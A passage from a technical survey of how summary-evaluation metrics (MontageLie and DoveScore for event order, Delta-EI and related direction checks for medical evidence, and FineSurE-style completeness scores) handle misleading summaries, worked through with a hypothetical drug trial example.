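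Recent metrics are designed to keep more context in each unit. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) represents a statement as a basic fact with qualifiers attached. "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" becomes a fact about France's population, with one qualifier for the year and another for the exclusion. If the year is wrong, one unit of three is marked wrong instead of the whole statement. Qualifiers can also express causes, sequence and sources, so they can represent a link that a summary states explicitly. A dropped attribution is harder to handle, because R2 contains no "according to the manufacturer" to turn into a qualifier.

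TriQua still reports the share of supported units. Its scores correlated at about 0.9 with human scores on ChatGPT biographies, but those human scores are also shares of supported atomic facts, so the test can't show whether a metric detects true facts that combine into something false.

Another approach rewrites each atomic fact so that it makes sense alone. *DnDScore* (2025) describes the tension between splitting, which removes context, and rewriting, which puts it back and leaves the checker to decide which part of the longer sentence to verify. Rewriting could help with merged referents. If a program reads D5 in the summary, directly after the death figures, it should expand the sentence to "By one year the difference in deaths had gone." The trial report doesn't support that, so a claim-level metric would catch the error. But a program that resolves "the difference" from the original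 report would restore the correct meaning and hide the error.

### How MontageLie is made

MontageLie tests whether metrics detect a false order of events. Zheng and colleagues built its 1,303 instances from SummScreen, a dataset of television episode transcripts and recaps, and BookSum, a dataset of book chapters and their summaries. Long stories suit this test because they contain many events whose order matters.

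MontageLie builds its false texts by shuffling the events of a true account to one of four degrees of disorder and having GPT-4o mini write a new text that tells the events in the new order. The aim is to deceive without introducing any false event. MontageLie also includes paraphrases of the correct texts as controls, because otherwise a metric might do well just by recognising that a model had rewritten the text. People checked the quality of the results, since a single invented event would let a claim-level metric reject a text for the wrong reason.

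An invented story shows what such shuffling can do:

- **True order.** Mara quarrels with her manager. The manager dismisses her. She starts drinking.
- **False order.** Mara starts drinking. She quarrels with her manager. The manager dismisses her.

The same three events happen in both versions, but in the true one Mara seems to drink because she lost her job, while in the false one she seems to lose her job because she drinks.

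MontageLie labels the second version false because the order is wrong, even if the change doesn't affect the conclusion. Many reorderings don't change a story's outcome, and few stories have an explicit verdict like D7. MontageLie therefore contains wrong sequences, some of which may suggest wrong causes, but no summaries labelled as reaching the opposite of the source's conclusion. It also doesn't test selection, dropped attributions or merged referents. It is the closest benchmark to the problem with R1, but a metric could score very well on it and still fail to detect that problem.

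### What the scores mean

These are average AUC-ROC figures on MontageLie, where 50 is chance:

| Method | What it scores | Average AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Atomic facts | 50.45 |
| SummaC-ZS | Pairs of sentences | 51.62 |
| SummaC-Conv | Pairs of sentences | 55.85 |
| AlignScore | Summary sentences against longer passages | 56.63 |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole texts | 63.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | Whole texts | 64.23 |

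A metric that checks facts perfectly but ignores their order should score 50, and FActScore scores 50.45. If each comparison uses about 1,300 correct texts and as many false ones, random variation alone would typically move a result by about a point, so FActScore's result is indistinguishable from chance. SummaC-ZS scores only slightly higher.

The other sentence-based scores are a little higher, probably because GPT-4o mini wrote new sentences instead of rearranging old ones. To make the false order read naturally, it might write, "After weeks of drinking, Mara quarrelled with her manager." No sentence in the source supports that, so a sentence-based metric can rightly lower the score. FActScore would split it into "Mara drank for weeks" and "Mara quarrelled with her manager", which are both true, and drop the word "after".

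That would explain why FActScore is lowest and AlignScore highest among the claim-level metrics. AlignScore's longer passages sometimes include both events and show which came first. In an episode transcript or a book chapter, though, the two events may be thousands of words apart. The explanation doesn't account for the four-point gap between SummaC-ZS and SummaC-Conv, which use the same pairs of sentences. SummaC-Conv may respond to other effects of the rewriting, since Ramprasad and Wallace found that its scores don't follow meaning closely.

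Reading the whole text helps only a little, since GPT-4o mini still scores just 64, about 14 points above chance. The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, so models from 2026 may do considerably better. The claim-level results should hold for longer, because even a far more capable checker can't recover an order that the splitter has removed.

MontageLie consists of English text that one model wrote from two kinds of narrative. A human writer might hide a false sequence of events more skilfully or signal it differently, and documents that make an argument, such as trial reports, may be easier or harder to check than stories.

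### DoveScore adds an order term

Zheng and colleagues also propose a metric, DoveScore, which checks both facts and order. It separates event facts, such as "The manager dismisses Mara", from descriptive facts, such as "Mara is a nurse", and checks both kinds against the source. A language model sorts the events into the order that the source supports, and DoveScore then compares that order with the summary's.

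The comparison counts inverted pairs. A summary with E events has P = E(E − 1)/2 pairs of events, and I of them may be in the wrong order. With D descriptive facts, and every fact correct, the score is

[D + E × (1 − I/P)] / (D + E).

Suppose a summary has six event facts and four descriptive facts, all correct, but tells the last event first. The six events form 15 pairs. The misplaced event is out of order with each of the other five, so 5 pairs are inverted and 10 are right. The score is (4 + 6 × 10/15) / 10 = 0.80, while the same summary would score 1 on FActScore.

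DoveScore's average AUC-ROC on MontageLie is 65.25, which is 8.6 points above AlignScore, the best claim-level metric, but only one point above GPT-4o mini reading whole texts. At the hardest level, DoveScore's score falls to 57.87, below the 59.24 of Qwen3-32B, the best whole-text judge at that level.

Part of the difficulty is in the formula, which penalizes small disturbances lightly:

| Ten-fact summary, six of the facts events | Inverted pairs | DoveScore |
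|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 0 of 15 | 1.00 |
| Two neighbouring events swapped | 1 of 15 | 0.96 |
| Last event told first | 5 of 15 | 0.80 |
| Order completely reversed | 15 of 15 | 0.40 |

Swapping two neighbouring events lowers the score by 0.04, while one descriptive fact that the checker wrongly rejects lowers it by 0.10. Ordinary fact-checking errors can therefore hide a single swap. The problem is worse in longer summaries, because 20 events form 190 pairs and one swap lowers the score by at most 0.005. The formula weights all pairs equally, much as FActScore weights all facts equally, even though one swap may be enough to turn a cause into an effect.

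DoveScore also depends on the model that sorts the events, and current models still do this poorly. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could identify how two events in a narrative were related in time. All four models were less accurate when the narrative told the later event first. GPT-6-Luna's accuracy fell from 44% to 28% and Gemini's from 45% to 21%. On those reversed pairs, about three quarters of the errors by GPT-6-Luna, Gemini and DeepSeek put the events in the order they were told. A regression that controlled for other factors found no significant effect of reversal, but according to the paper, it couldn't have detected one.

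That study also found that the order of a list of events affected models' answers, especially Gemini's. This is a risk for any metric that asks a model to sort a summary's events. If the list is in the summary's order, the model may leave it unchanged and miss the inversion. Shuffling the list first would reduce that bias.

A faithful text can also tell events out of order. In the drug X report, D3 comes after the first results but begins "Before the trial". A metric that treats sentence order as the order of events would penalize a summary for correctly copying the report's order. To avoid that, the metric has to use the time expressions in the summary as well as the position of each sentence.

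### Reporting order separately

An evaluator can report scores for facts and order separately instead of combining them in one number. *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a system that builds histories of mental-health patients from their records, shows why this is useful. A language-model judge gave all 52 of its summaries the top band for faithfulness, with five distorted claims in total. It also found 257 events placed at the wrong time, about five per summary. More than 96% of events were placed at the right time, but nearly all the errors the judge found were in the timing, and a score for supported claims alone would have missed them.

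Questions can test order too. *QEVA* (2026), a metric for video summaries, lists a video's main events in order, then picks pairs and generates questions about which event came first. A wrong answer identifies a specific pair that a user could check. Because the questions come from the video, they can also cover events that a summary leaves out, which DoveScore's comparison doesn't.

*LongNovel* (2026), a later benchmark, has 600 test summaries of Chinese and English fiction from 16,000 to about 100,000 tokens long. Half the summaries contain errors. One of the eight error types swaps two events, while others change names or numbers, or invent events. LongNovel tests newer models than MontageLie does, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But its main measure is whether a model recognises that a summary contains any error, so a model could do fairly well by finding wrong names and invented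 events. MontageLie's more uniform design is better for measuring sensitivity to order.

### Drug X under DoveScore

DoveScore can catch one of the misleading versions of the trial summary. This version adds "The manufacturer said that X should become standard treatment" to the end of R1 but omits "before the trial", so the opinion looks like a response to the results. If D1 gives three descriptive facts and the other sentences give three events, two of the three event pairs are inverted, because the manufacturer's statement should come before both results. The DoveScore is then (3 + 3 × 1/3) / 6 = 0.67, compared with a FActScore of 1.

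Every fact in R1 is correct and no event is out of order, so I is 0 and R1 scores 1, the same as F. A better sorter or different pair weights would not change this score, because the calculation does not include the deaths.

*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) studies misleading stories built from true fragments. It distinguishes between whether each fragment is true, how well the fragments together support the conclusion, and whether the reader accepts that conclusion. For R1, DoveScore can confirm that the fragments are true and in order, but it doesn't test whether early improvements in breathing and walking justify using the drug, or whether a reader would think they do.

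## Medical summaries: comparing the direction of the finding

Since at least 2020, researchers who generate summaries of medical evidence have directly compared a summary's conclusion with that of a trusted text. They compare the effect direction, which is whether a text reports that a treatment increases, decreases or does not change an outcome. If the directions differ, the summary is wrong about its main point, no matter how many of its other statements are supported.

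Most of this work uses systematic reviews, in which experts collect the trials on one clinical question and state what they show together. Cochrane publishes thousands of these reviews, and each abstract includes a short section of authors' conclusions. That section can serve as a reference summary, a human-written example of what a good summary would say. The main direction metrics compare a generated summary with the reference, not with the trials, so they need a reference for every summary they score.

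### From two classes to three

*Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs* (Wallace, Saha and colleagues, 2020) used 4,528 Cochrane reviews to train and test five versions of BART. Each version wrote summaries from the titles and abstracts of the trials, with the review authors' conclusions as the reference. The summaries read well, but when a doctor compared 100 from each version with the references, only 34 to 54 per version agreed at least moderately on the key findings.

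Their automatic metric, findings-JSD, works in three steps:

1. One model finds the sentence in each summary that reports the main finding.
2. Another model estimates the probabilities that this sentence reports a significant difference or no significant difference.
3. The metric compares the probabilities for the generated summary with those for the reference.

For the comparison it uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their midpoint, (P + Q)/2, the divergence is

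½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M).

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

The data used to train the second model distinguished significant increases from significant decreases, but Wallace and colleagues merged the two into one class. Suppose a reference reports more deaths, with probabilities of 0.8 for an increase, 0.1 for a decrease and 0.1 for no change. A generated summary reports fewer deaths, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. After the merger, both have a probability of 0.9 for a significant change and 0.1 for no change, so Findings-JSD is 0 even though the summary reverses the finding.

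Findings-JSD was weak even for the errors it can detect. It explained about 5% of the variation in the doctor's ratings, and it couldn't separate two versions of BART that the doctor had rated 2.92 and 3.46 out of 5. The ratings were also uncertain. On a later set of summaries, a second doctor's scores were 1.62 points higher on average. The two doctors disagreed most often when a reference described a lack of reliable evidence but hinted at a small benefit.

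The Delta-EI metric, introduced in *MS²* (DeYoung, Beltagy and colleagues, 2021), distinguishes increases from decreases. MS² is a dataset of 20,000 reviews and the 470,000 studies they summarize, and EI stands for "evidence inference", the task of working out what a trial found from its text. For each pair of a treatment and an outcome, such as drug X and deaths, a classifier estimates the probabilities of an increase, a decrease and no change, once from the reference summary and once from the generated one. Delta-EI is the distance between these two distributions, averaged over all pairs, so lower scores are better.

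For example, a reference might report more deaths on X while the generated summary reports no difference:

| | Increase | Decrease | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Generated summary | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Midpoint | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.45 |

For the reference, the sum in the formula is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.45), or 0.46 + 0 − 0.15 = 0.31. The sum for the generated summary has the same terms in a different order, so the divergence is also 0.31 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. DeYoung and colleagues use the square root of the divergence, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0.56. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 0.83 when each distribution assigns probability 1 to a different direction.

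If the generated summary had instead reported fewer deaths, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the distance would still be 0.56. Delta-EI can detect such a reversal, but it gives no larger a distance for a change from harm to benefit than for a change from harm to no effect.

The average can also hide a false conclusion among the other outcomes, just as the other sentences can hide one in SummaC. The MS² software pairs every treatment it finds in a review's abstract with every outcome, which gives about 18 pairs per review, including some that nobody studied. A complete reversal on one of 18 pairs raises the score by at most 0.05.

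### One opposite conclusion in 133 summaries

DeYoung and colleagues also had people compare the main direction in 150 generated summaries with the direction in their references. They excluded 17 references that didn't report whether the treatment worked. Of the remaining 133 generated summaries, 67 had the same direction as the reference:

| Generated summary | Reference: positive effect | Reference: no effect | Reference: negative effect | Reference: too little evidence |
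|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive effect | 56 | 3 | 1 | 19 |
| No effect | 13 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Negative effect | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Too little evidence | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Unusable or no direction | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

A program that always reported a positive effect would have matched 82 of the 133 references, more than the trained model did. Half of the model's summaries were wrong, but only one reversed the finding, by reporting a positive effect where the reference reported a negative one. The most common error, made in 19 summaries, was reporting a positive effect where the reference reported too little evidence.

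Those 19 summaries could lead a doctor to prescribe a treatment that nobody has shown to work, but "it works" isn't the opposite of "we don't know". The same difficulty arises when researchers create false claims for testing. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) turns "Vitamin A significantly increases serum iron" into a false claim by changing "increases" to "decreases", and contains 6,962 such pairs of true and false claims. A trial that found no significant effect has no clear opposite, so the paper labels those results "uncertain".

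The MS² figures describe a system from 2021 and are not a guide to how often current models make these errors.

### Metrics and people rank the systems differently

*Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2023) tested whether metrics such as Delta-EI agree with human judgments. Annotators answered eight questions about each of 597 summaries generated by six systems for Cochrane reviews. The questions covered fluency, the patients, the treatment and the outcome, as well as the direction and strength of the claim in both the generated summary and the reference.

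When two people labelled the same summary, they agreed on the direction of the finding 90% of the time, for both reference and generated summaries. They agreed on whether the outcomes matched only 36% of the time, although many of the disagreements were between neighbouring answers such as "agree" and "partly agree".

The metrics, however, barely correlated with the human labels for direction. Delta-EI had a correlation of −0.06 with agreement on direction. Lower Delta-EI scores are better, so the sign is right, but the correlation is close to zero. A score that Wang and colleagues call NLI had a correlation of −0.01. This score measures similarity, not entailment, despite its name. It uses a model trained on NLI data to convert each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how similar the two lists are. Two sentences that differ only in "increases" and "decreases"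 share nearly all their content, so they may score as very similar.

The rankings of the six systems, with 1 as the best, show how large the differences can be:

| System | Direction, judged by people | Delta-EI | NLI similarity | Overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LED-base-16k | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| BART-large | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| ITTC-1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| SciSpace | 4 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| BART (baseline) | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
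| ITTC-2 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Across the six systems, the rank correlation with human-judged direction is about −0.26 for both Delta-EI and NLI similarity. With so few systems, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance, so it isn't evidence that the metrics give higher scores to summaries with the wrong direction. Still, anyone who chose the system with the best Delta-EI score would have chosen the one that people ranked last for direction.

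The last column comes from five people who repeatedly chose which of two summaries more accurately reflected the reference. Their combined ranking has almost no correlation with the ranking for direction (0.03), and it places ITTC-2 second even though ITTC-2 was worst on direction. Wang and colleagues found that these preferences followed fluency and the match of patients, treatments and outcomes more closely than direction. People may therefore miss reversed findings when asked about accuracy in general, though they give consistent answers when asked specifically about direction.

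A system can also get the direction right by repeating a stock phrase. Wang and colleagues found some seven-word phrases in up to 70% of a system's summaries, and most of the long repeated phrases came from the training data. Some of them state a conclusion, such as "there is insufficient evidence to support the use". A system that often writes this will match references that happen to agree, even if its summaries don't depend on the trial results.

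### Supported by the trials, with a different conclusion

*Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)* (Shaib, Li and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest real counterpart to R1. For 50 Cochrane reviews, GPT-3 summarized each trial and then stated an overall conclusion from the evidence. Experts with medical training compared this conclusion with the trial summaries and Cochrane's conclusion. Most of GPT-3's conclusions had support in the trial summaries, but more than half disagreed with Cochrane's. GPT-3 also reported a benefit more often than the Cochrane reviews did.

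Shaib and colleagues suggest that GPT-3's summaries may disagree with Cochrane reviews because the model often copied sentences from its input with few changes. Its conclusion could therefore agree with some of the trials without reflecting all of them. A claim-level metric would give such a summary a high score because each sentence has a supporting passage in the input. However, a disagreement with Cochrane isn't always a reversal, since Cochrane authors are often more cautious and can discount weak trials.

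In *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023) directly tested whether a summary's verdict reflects the balance of its inputs. Their test works at the document level and doesn't need a reference summary. They ran it on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and on Cochrane reviews.

For films, a program estimated how positive each summary was. For human-written summaries, this estimate had a correlation of 0.84 with the share of critics who liked the film. The correlation was 0.90 for GPT-4's summaries and ranged from 0.44 to 0.79 for the other models' summaries.

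The program RobotReviewer classified each summary by whether it reported a significant effect. The correct answer came from the review's meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of its trials. RobotReviewer's classification matched the meta-analysis for 64% of GPT-4's summaries and 68.6% of the human-written ones. But only 31% to 35% of the reviews found a significant effect, depending on the part of the dataset, so always answering "not significant" would be right 65% to 69% of the time. A classifier this weak can't reliably show whether a particular summary is right. It also can't distinguish benefit from harm, because its only classes are "significant" and "not significant".

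DeYoung and colleagues then changed the inputs in two ways. First, they shuffled the documents, up to 100 times for each film or medical review. The order shouldn't matter, but for most models it changed how positive the film summaries were and whether the medical summaries reported a significant effect. GPT-4 varied less than most models on the medical reviews.

DeYoung and colleagues next changed the balance of the evidence. For films with mixed reviews, they removed the positive reviews in steps of 10% until none remained, and did the same with the negative ones. The summaries should have changed gradually, but they tended to swing between clearly positive and clearly negative, and only a large change in the inputs moved them. For 139 medical reviews with conflicting trials, the researchers removed trials until the result of the meta-analysis changed. The finding in GPT-4's summaries matched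 the new result 53% of the time, compared with 64% in the original test. Some older models' scores rose, though, and because the classifier is so weak, the medical results are much less convincing than the film results.

One remedy is to generate several different summaries and choose the one whose verdict best fits the inputs. For the comedy *You Don't Mess with the Zohan*, which 37% of critics liked, five candidates had sentiment scores from 0.24 to 0.43. The method chose the one at 0.41 because it was closest to 0.37. Across all films, this raised the correlation for PRIMERA, a model designed for summarizing several documents, from 0.78 to 0.88.

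For medical reviews, the method takes a majority vote of the trials and withholds the summary if no candidate summary agrees with the result. It withheld 45% of GPT-4's summaries, and the accuracy of the rest was only 64%, partly because a majority vote ignores trial size. If two small trials of a treatment found no effect on deaths and one large trial found twice as many deaths, the vote would favour "no significant effect", even though the large trial might determine the result of the meta-analysis.

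### Summaries of a single trial

*FACTPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests summaries that each have only one source. GPT-4, Llama-2 and Alpaca wrote 345 plain-language summaries of 115 trial abstracts. Two senior medical students rated how well the summaries reported each of a trial's findings: 4 for accurate, 3 for vague or slightly inaccurate, 2 for inaccurate and 1 for not mentioned. GPT-4's summaries averaged 3.25. Alpaca's averaged 3.46, mainly because it copied much of the original wording.

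One abstract described a study of whether raloxifene prevents the bone damage that diabetes causes in rats. Llama-2's summary turned the purpose of the study into a positive result by describing raloxifene as a medicine that "can help prevent diabetes from causing weak bones".

These are the correlations between several automatic scores and the ratings for findings:

| Method | Correlation with ratings of findings |
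|---|---|
| DAE | 0.10 |
| QuestEval | 0.30 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 |
| QAFactEval | 0.34 |
| GPT-4, asked to rate the findings and other details | 0.52 |

Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact, because it uses each method's overall score to predict ratings of one aspect of the summary, the finding. But the finding is what a reader most needs from a trial summary, and scores from the three claim-level metrics examined in earlier sections are only moderately related to those ratings.

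FactPICO's ratings also count omissions, so R1 would get the lowest rating for the deaths, but averaging the ratings hides this. With three findings (breathlessness, walking distance and deaths), R1 would get 4, 4 and 1, for an average of 3. F would get 1, 1 and 4, for an average of 2, although F is the faithful summary. The separate ratings are more useful here because they show which finding is missing.

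### What newer models get wrong

It is still uncertain how often current models reverse a medical finding. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compares conclusions by AI agents with those of Cochrane reviews and lists a wrong effect direction as its first failure mode. One of its examples comes from o3-deep-research, an OpenAI system that searches for sources and writes reports. Agents also often emphasized a few prominent outcomes, such as deaths or pain, and omitted others that matter to patients, such as quality of life. R1 omits the deaths instead, but in both cases the reader sees only part of the trade-off.

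*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025) measured a related error, overgeneralization, in nearly 5,000 summaries by ten models. Most of the models made broader claims than the original texts, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The newer models did so more than the older ones, though even the newer ones are now old. For drug X, a model might broaden "In the first month, patients on X were less breathless" to "X relieves breathlessness." The direction is still right, but the summary omits that the benefit was only an early one.

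In *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator compared 51 generated summaries with their clinical trials and scored each from 1 to 3 on six aspects of faithfulness. The summaries scored lowest on unsupported claims, averaging 1.55, and next lowest on factual accuracy, averaging 2.29. An unsupported claim might reverse the trial's conclusion or merely add a harmless explanation, so these averages don't show how often the summaries reversed a conclusion.

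### Applying the method to drug X

With F as the reference summary, each kind of direction check gives R1 and R2 the same result, but the three checks don't all agree with one another:

| Check | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings-JSD | Probably matches F | Probably matches F |
| Delta-EI, for deaths | Probably differs from F, because it omits the deaths | Probably differs from F, because it omits the deaths |
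| Main direction, judged by a person | Differs from F | Differs from F |

Findings-JSD probably fails because F reports a difference in deaths and R1 reports a difference in breathlessness. Both count as significant differences, even though one is a harm and the other a benefit.

Delta-EI compares the direction of the finding on deaths in both summaries. R1 doesn't mention deaths, but the classifier has no class for a missing outcome, so it must assign one of its three directions. The most likely is "no change", which accounts for 57% of the labels for reviews in MS². That gives the same distributions as the worked example above and a distance of 0.56. Delta-EI would therefore separate R1 from F, which most claim-level metrics can't do. But a harmless summary that described only how the trial was run would get the same penalty.

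R2 omits the deaths, so it differs from F for the same reason as R1. Its false recommendation probably wouldn't affect the score, because "X should become standard treatment" contains no outcome that rises or falls. *MS²* deliberately leaves recommendations for medical practice out of its reference summaries, so D7 wouldn't appear in the reference. If R2 had reported the deaths correctly, it would probably match F on them, and Delta-EI would miss the false advice.

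The third check works best because it covers the treatment as a whole. R1 suggests a benefit, while F reports a harm. The MS² annotators made this kind of judgment, and Wang and colleagues found that people usually agree on it. The summaries in their study generally stated a direction, though, so agreement might be lower for a summary like R1 that only implies one.

An automatic version of this comparison would need a very accurate classifier. Suppose 10 of 1,000 summaries reverse the finding, and the classifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would flag 9 real reversals and 99 acceptable summaries, so a person would have to read about 12 flagged summaries to find each reversal.

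Most users also have no reference summary, because if they did they could read that instead. They could take the verdict from the source, which is easy for drug X because D7 states it. They could also use the trial's primary end point, the main outcome that a trial is designed to test. In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) labelled 250 cancer trials positive or negative by whether they met their primary end point, to find out whether language models can detect spin. Spin is the presentation of results in a way that misleads readers about how well a treatment works. The end point is useful here because its verdict doesn't depend on the wording of a paper's conclusions. But if the primary end point of the drug X trial had been breathlessness at one month, the trial would count as positive, and R1 would pass despite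 leaving out the deaths.

The same approach could work outside medicine wherever a document's conclusion has only a few possible values. A judgment of the European Court of Human Rights either finds a violation of a particular right or doesn't, so a program could compare that finding with the summary's. A policy report that recommends a measure only under certain conditions is much harder to reduce to a label. Even for medical reviews, the MS² annotators had to add a label for insufficient evidence. For R1, the most useful extra label would be "not reported", because it would distinguish a summary that omits the deaths from one that claims X has no effect on them.

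## Checking what is left out and how sentences are linked

Claim-level metrics check each unit of a summary separately, so they don't measure what the summary omits or how its sentences connect. Researchers have tried to add both checks while still working with separate units. To check for omissions, they list the important facts and count how many the summary retains. To check connections, they use discourse structure, the relations such as cause, contrast and concession between parts of a text.

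### Counting key facts

Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, give a language model two tasks. It labels every summary sentence as correct or as containing a particular kind of error. It also takes a list of key facts, each a short sentence with one important piece of information, and decides which of them a reader could infer from the summary. The results give three scores:

- faithfulness = correct summary sentences / all summary sentences
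- completeness = key facts conveyed by the summary / all key facts
- conciseness = summary sentences that convey a key fact / all summary sentences

Faithfulness is scored claim by claim, so F and R1 both score 1, even though F reports the deaths and the authors' verdict and R1 reports only the early benefits. Completeness could separate them, depending on which key facts are listed. If the list comes from F, used as a reference summary, F scores 1 and R1 scores 1/3 because the two share only D1. But if the list comes from the report and contains D1, D2, D4, D6 and D7, each summary conveys three of the five facts and scores 0.6, the same tie that QuestEval's source questions produced.

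Song and colleagues prefer lists written by people, who understand what matters in a field such as medicine. They tested completeness on 2,500 news summaries, for which people wrote the key facts and judged which ones each summary contained. FineSurE's scores correlated at 0.69 with the human scores, compared with 0.48 for ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with a reference summary. When GPT-4 also wrote the list, the correlation fell to 0.57. The 0.69 mainly reflects how well the model matches facts to sentences, because the human scores use the same list. The 0.57 also depends on how well the model chooses the facts, which is the harder part for drug X.

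A completeness score can't replace a consistency check. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) notes that FineSurE's completeness and conciseness scores do not directly assess faithfulness. For example, adding "X should become standard treatment" to F would leave its completeness score unchanged.

### Main facts and supporting facts

FineSurE gives every key fact the same weight. *Preserving What Matters*, whose key questions came up earlier, also extracts 20 to 100 facts from each document and labels each one as a main point or a supporting detail. Its Fact Preservation Score is

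FPS = (M_s / M_c) × (1 − S_s / S_c).

M_c and S_c are the numbers of main and supporting facts in the document's list, and M_s and S_s are how many of each the summary preserves. The first factor rises as the summary preserves more main facts, and the second falls as it preserves more supporting ones.

The labels decide what happens to drug X:

| Facts labelled as main | F | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| D6, D7 | 2/2 × (1 − 1/5) = 0.80 | 0/2 × (1 − 3/5) = 0 |
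| D2, D4, D6, D7 | 2/4 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.33 | 2/4 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.33 |
| D2, D4 | 0/2 × (1 − 3/5) = 0 | 2/2 × (1 − 1/5) = 0.80 |

R1 fails and F passes only if the deaths and the verdict are labeled as main facts and the early benefits are not. The second row labels all three as main facts, which is also reasonable, but it produces a tie.

The penalty for detail can also make a fuller, more balanced summary score lower. With the labels in the first row, for example, adding D2, D4 and D5 to F lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.20. Copying the entire report scores 0, the same as R1. A user would need to see the two factors separately to know whether a low score means missing deaths or too much detail.

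The fact score handles R2 better than the matching question score, which gives credit even for a wrong answer. The fact score gives a summary credit for a fact only if the summary conveys it, so R2 gets no credit for D7.

On 445 contracts, a language-model judge gave eight summarizers hallucination scores within 0.002 of each other on a scale up to 1. Their fact preservation scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.50. This wider spread makes the models easier to rank, but *Preserving What Matters* has not yet compared the rankings with people's preferences. On a set of bug-report screenshots, the human-written summaries scored 0.40, lower than those of seven of the eight models. The models may be better at keeping main points, or GPT-4.1, which labelled the facts, may count different points as main than people would.

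### Penalizing brevity

Every summary omits something, so a coverage score can penalize a summary for being short, as QuestEval's recall score does. On the contracts, every model's summaries left out at least 80% of the extracted facts on average, and most of those omissions were presumably harmless.

Brevity can lower scores meant to measure invention. In *Preserving What Matters*, five models compressed groups of related documents into 100 words, and the judge's hallucination scores fell by about 5 points on a 10-point scale, where a lower score means more hallucination. According to the paper, this happened because the judge compared a very short summary with a much longer text and treated dropped details as unsupported, not because the models had started inventing things.

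Comparing summaries of similar length removes some of this bias, and so does separating main facts from details. But F and R1 are already the same length, and the second row of the table shows that they can still tie. What distinguishes R1's omissions is their effect on the reader. One could test that by putting an omitted fact back into the summary and asking whether the reader's conclusion would change:

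| Fact restored | Effect on R1's suggestion that X is worth taking | Effect on F's conclusion that X should not be used |
|---|---|---|
| D2, less breathless in the first month | Already included | None |
| D3, the manufacturer's earlier opinion | None | None |
| D4, longer walking distance at one month | Already included | None |
| D5, difference gone by one year | Weakens it | None |
| D6, more deaths on X | Reverses it | Already included |
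| D7, the authors' verdict | Reverses it | Already included |

None of the facts missing from F would change its conclusion, so F passes however short it is. The test would miss facts that change the conclusion only in combination, such as two death counts in separate sentences. It also needs reliable predictions of what readers would conclude, and a long document could require hundreds of them.

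Evidence from news suggests that restoring omitted facts is a sensible approach. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) compared news previews (a headline and an image) with the full context of the story. Previews are much like very short summaries. They misled readers mainly because they left out background, and adding that background or a missing condition was often enough to prevent the wrong inference.

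The kind of fact omitted may also be a clue. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) used a language model to sort omissions in news into eight types. One is severity omission, which plays down risks and would include R1's missing deaths. Complexity omissions, which simplify a complicated issue, were more common in real news. A checker could treat a missing risk as more serious than a missing complication, though either can be harmless or misleading.

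A checker has to find an omission before judging it. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), LLM judges looked for facts missing from clinical notes. One scoring rule counted only facts that the judge marked as entirely absent. It detected 46.9% of the omissions in an exploratory round and 22.9% on 131 new cases, where it also wrongly flagged 8.5% of the complete notes. The judge also graded the severity of missing facts, which a checker would need to do to rank the deaths above the walking distance.

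*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) changes a chosen fact in the source and measures how much the model's response depends on it, instead of searching the summary for the fact. If changing the number of deaths in a report has no effect on the summary, the summarizer probably ignored the deaths. This method distinguished omitted facts from included ones with all four models tested. However, the source's wording also affected the results, and someone still has to choose which fact to change.

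### Half-truths

Fact-checkers face the same problem with political claims. *Beware of deception* (Singamsetty, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) defines a half-truth as a partly true statement that intentionally omits details that would significantly change its meaning. One example is a claim that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for a census, made without mentioning that the government would provide them.

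They note that a hidden fact often neither supports nor contradicts the claim, so an NLI model should label it neutral. Their system therefore selects up to two sentences from an explanation by the fact-checking site PolitiFact: the one the model most confidently labels as supporting or contradicting the claim, and the one it most confidently labels neutral. A classifier using only these sentences reached an F1 of 0.82 when labelling claims true, half-true or false, compared with 0.72 with the full explanation.

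This shortcut would be hard to apply to summaries. A PolitiFact explanation contains about six sentences that a fact-checker has already chosen as relevant, so a neutral sentence may well be the hidden fact. In a full document, most sentences are neutral towards any given claim. For R1, the sentences about the deaths and about the manufacturer's old opinion would both be neutral.

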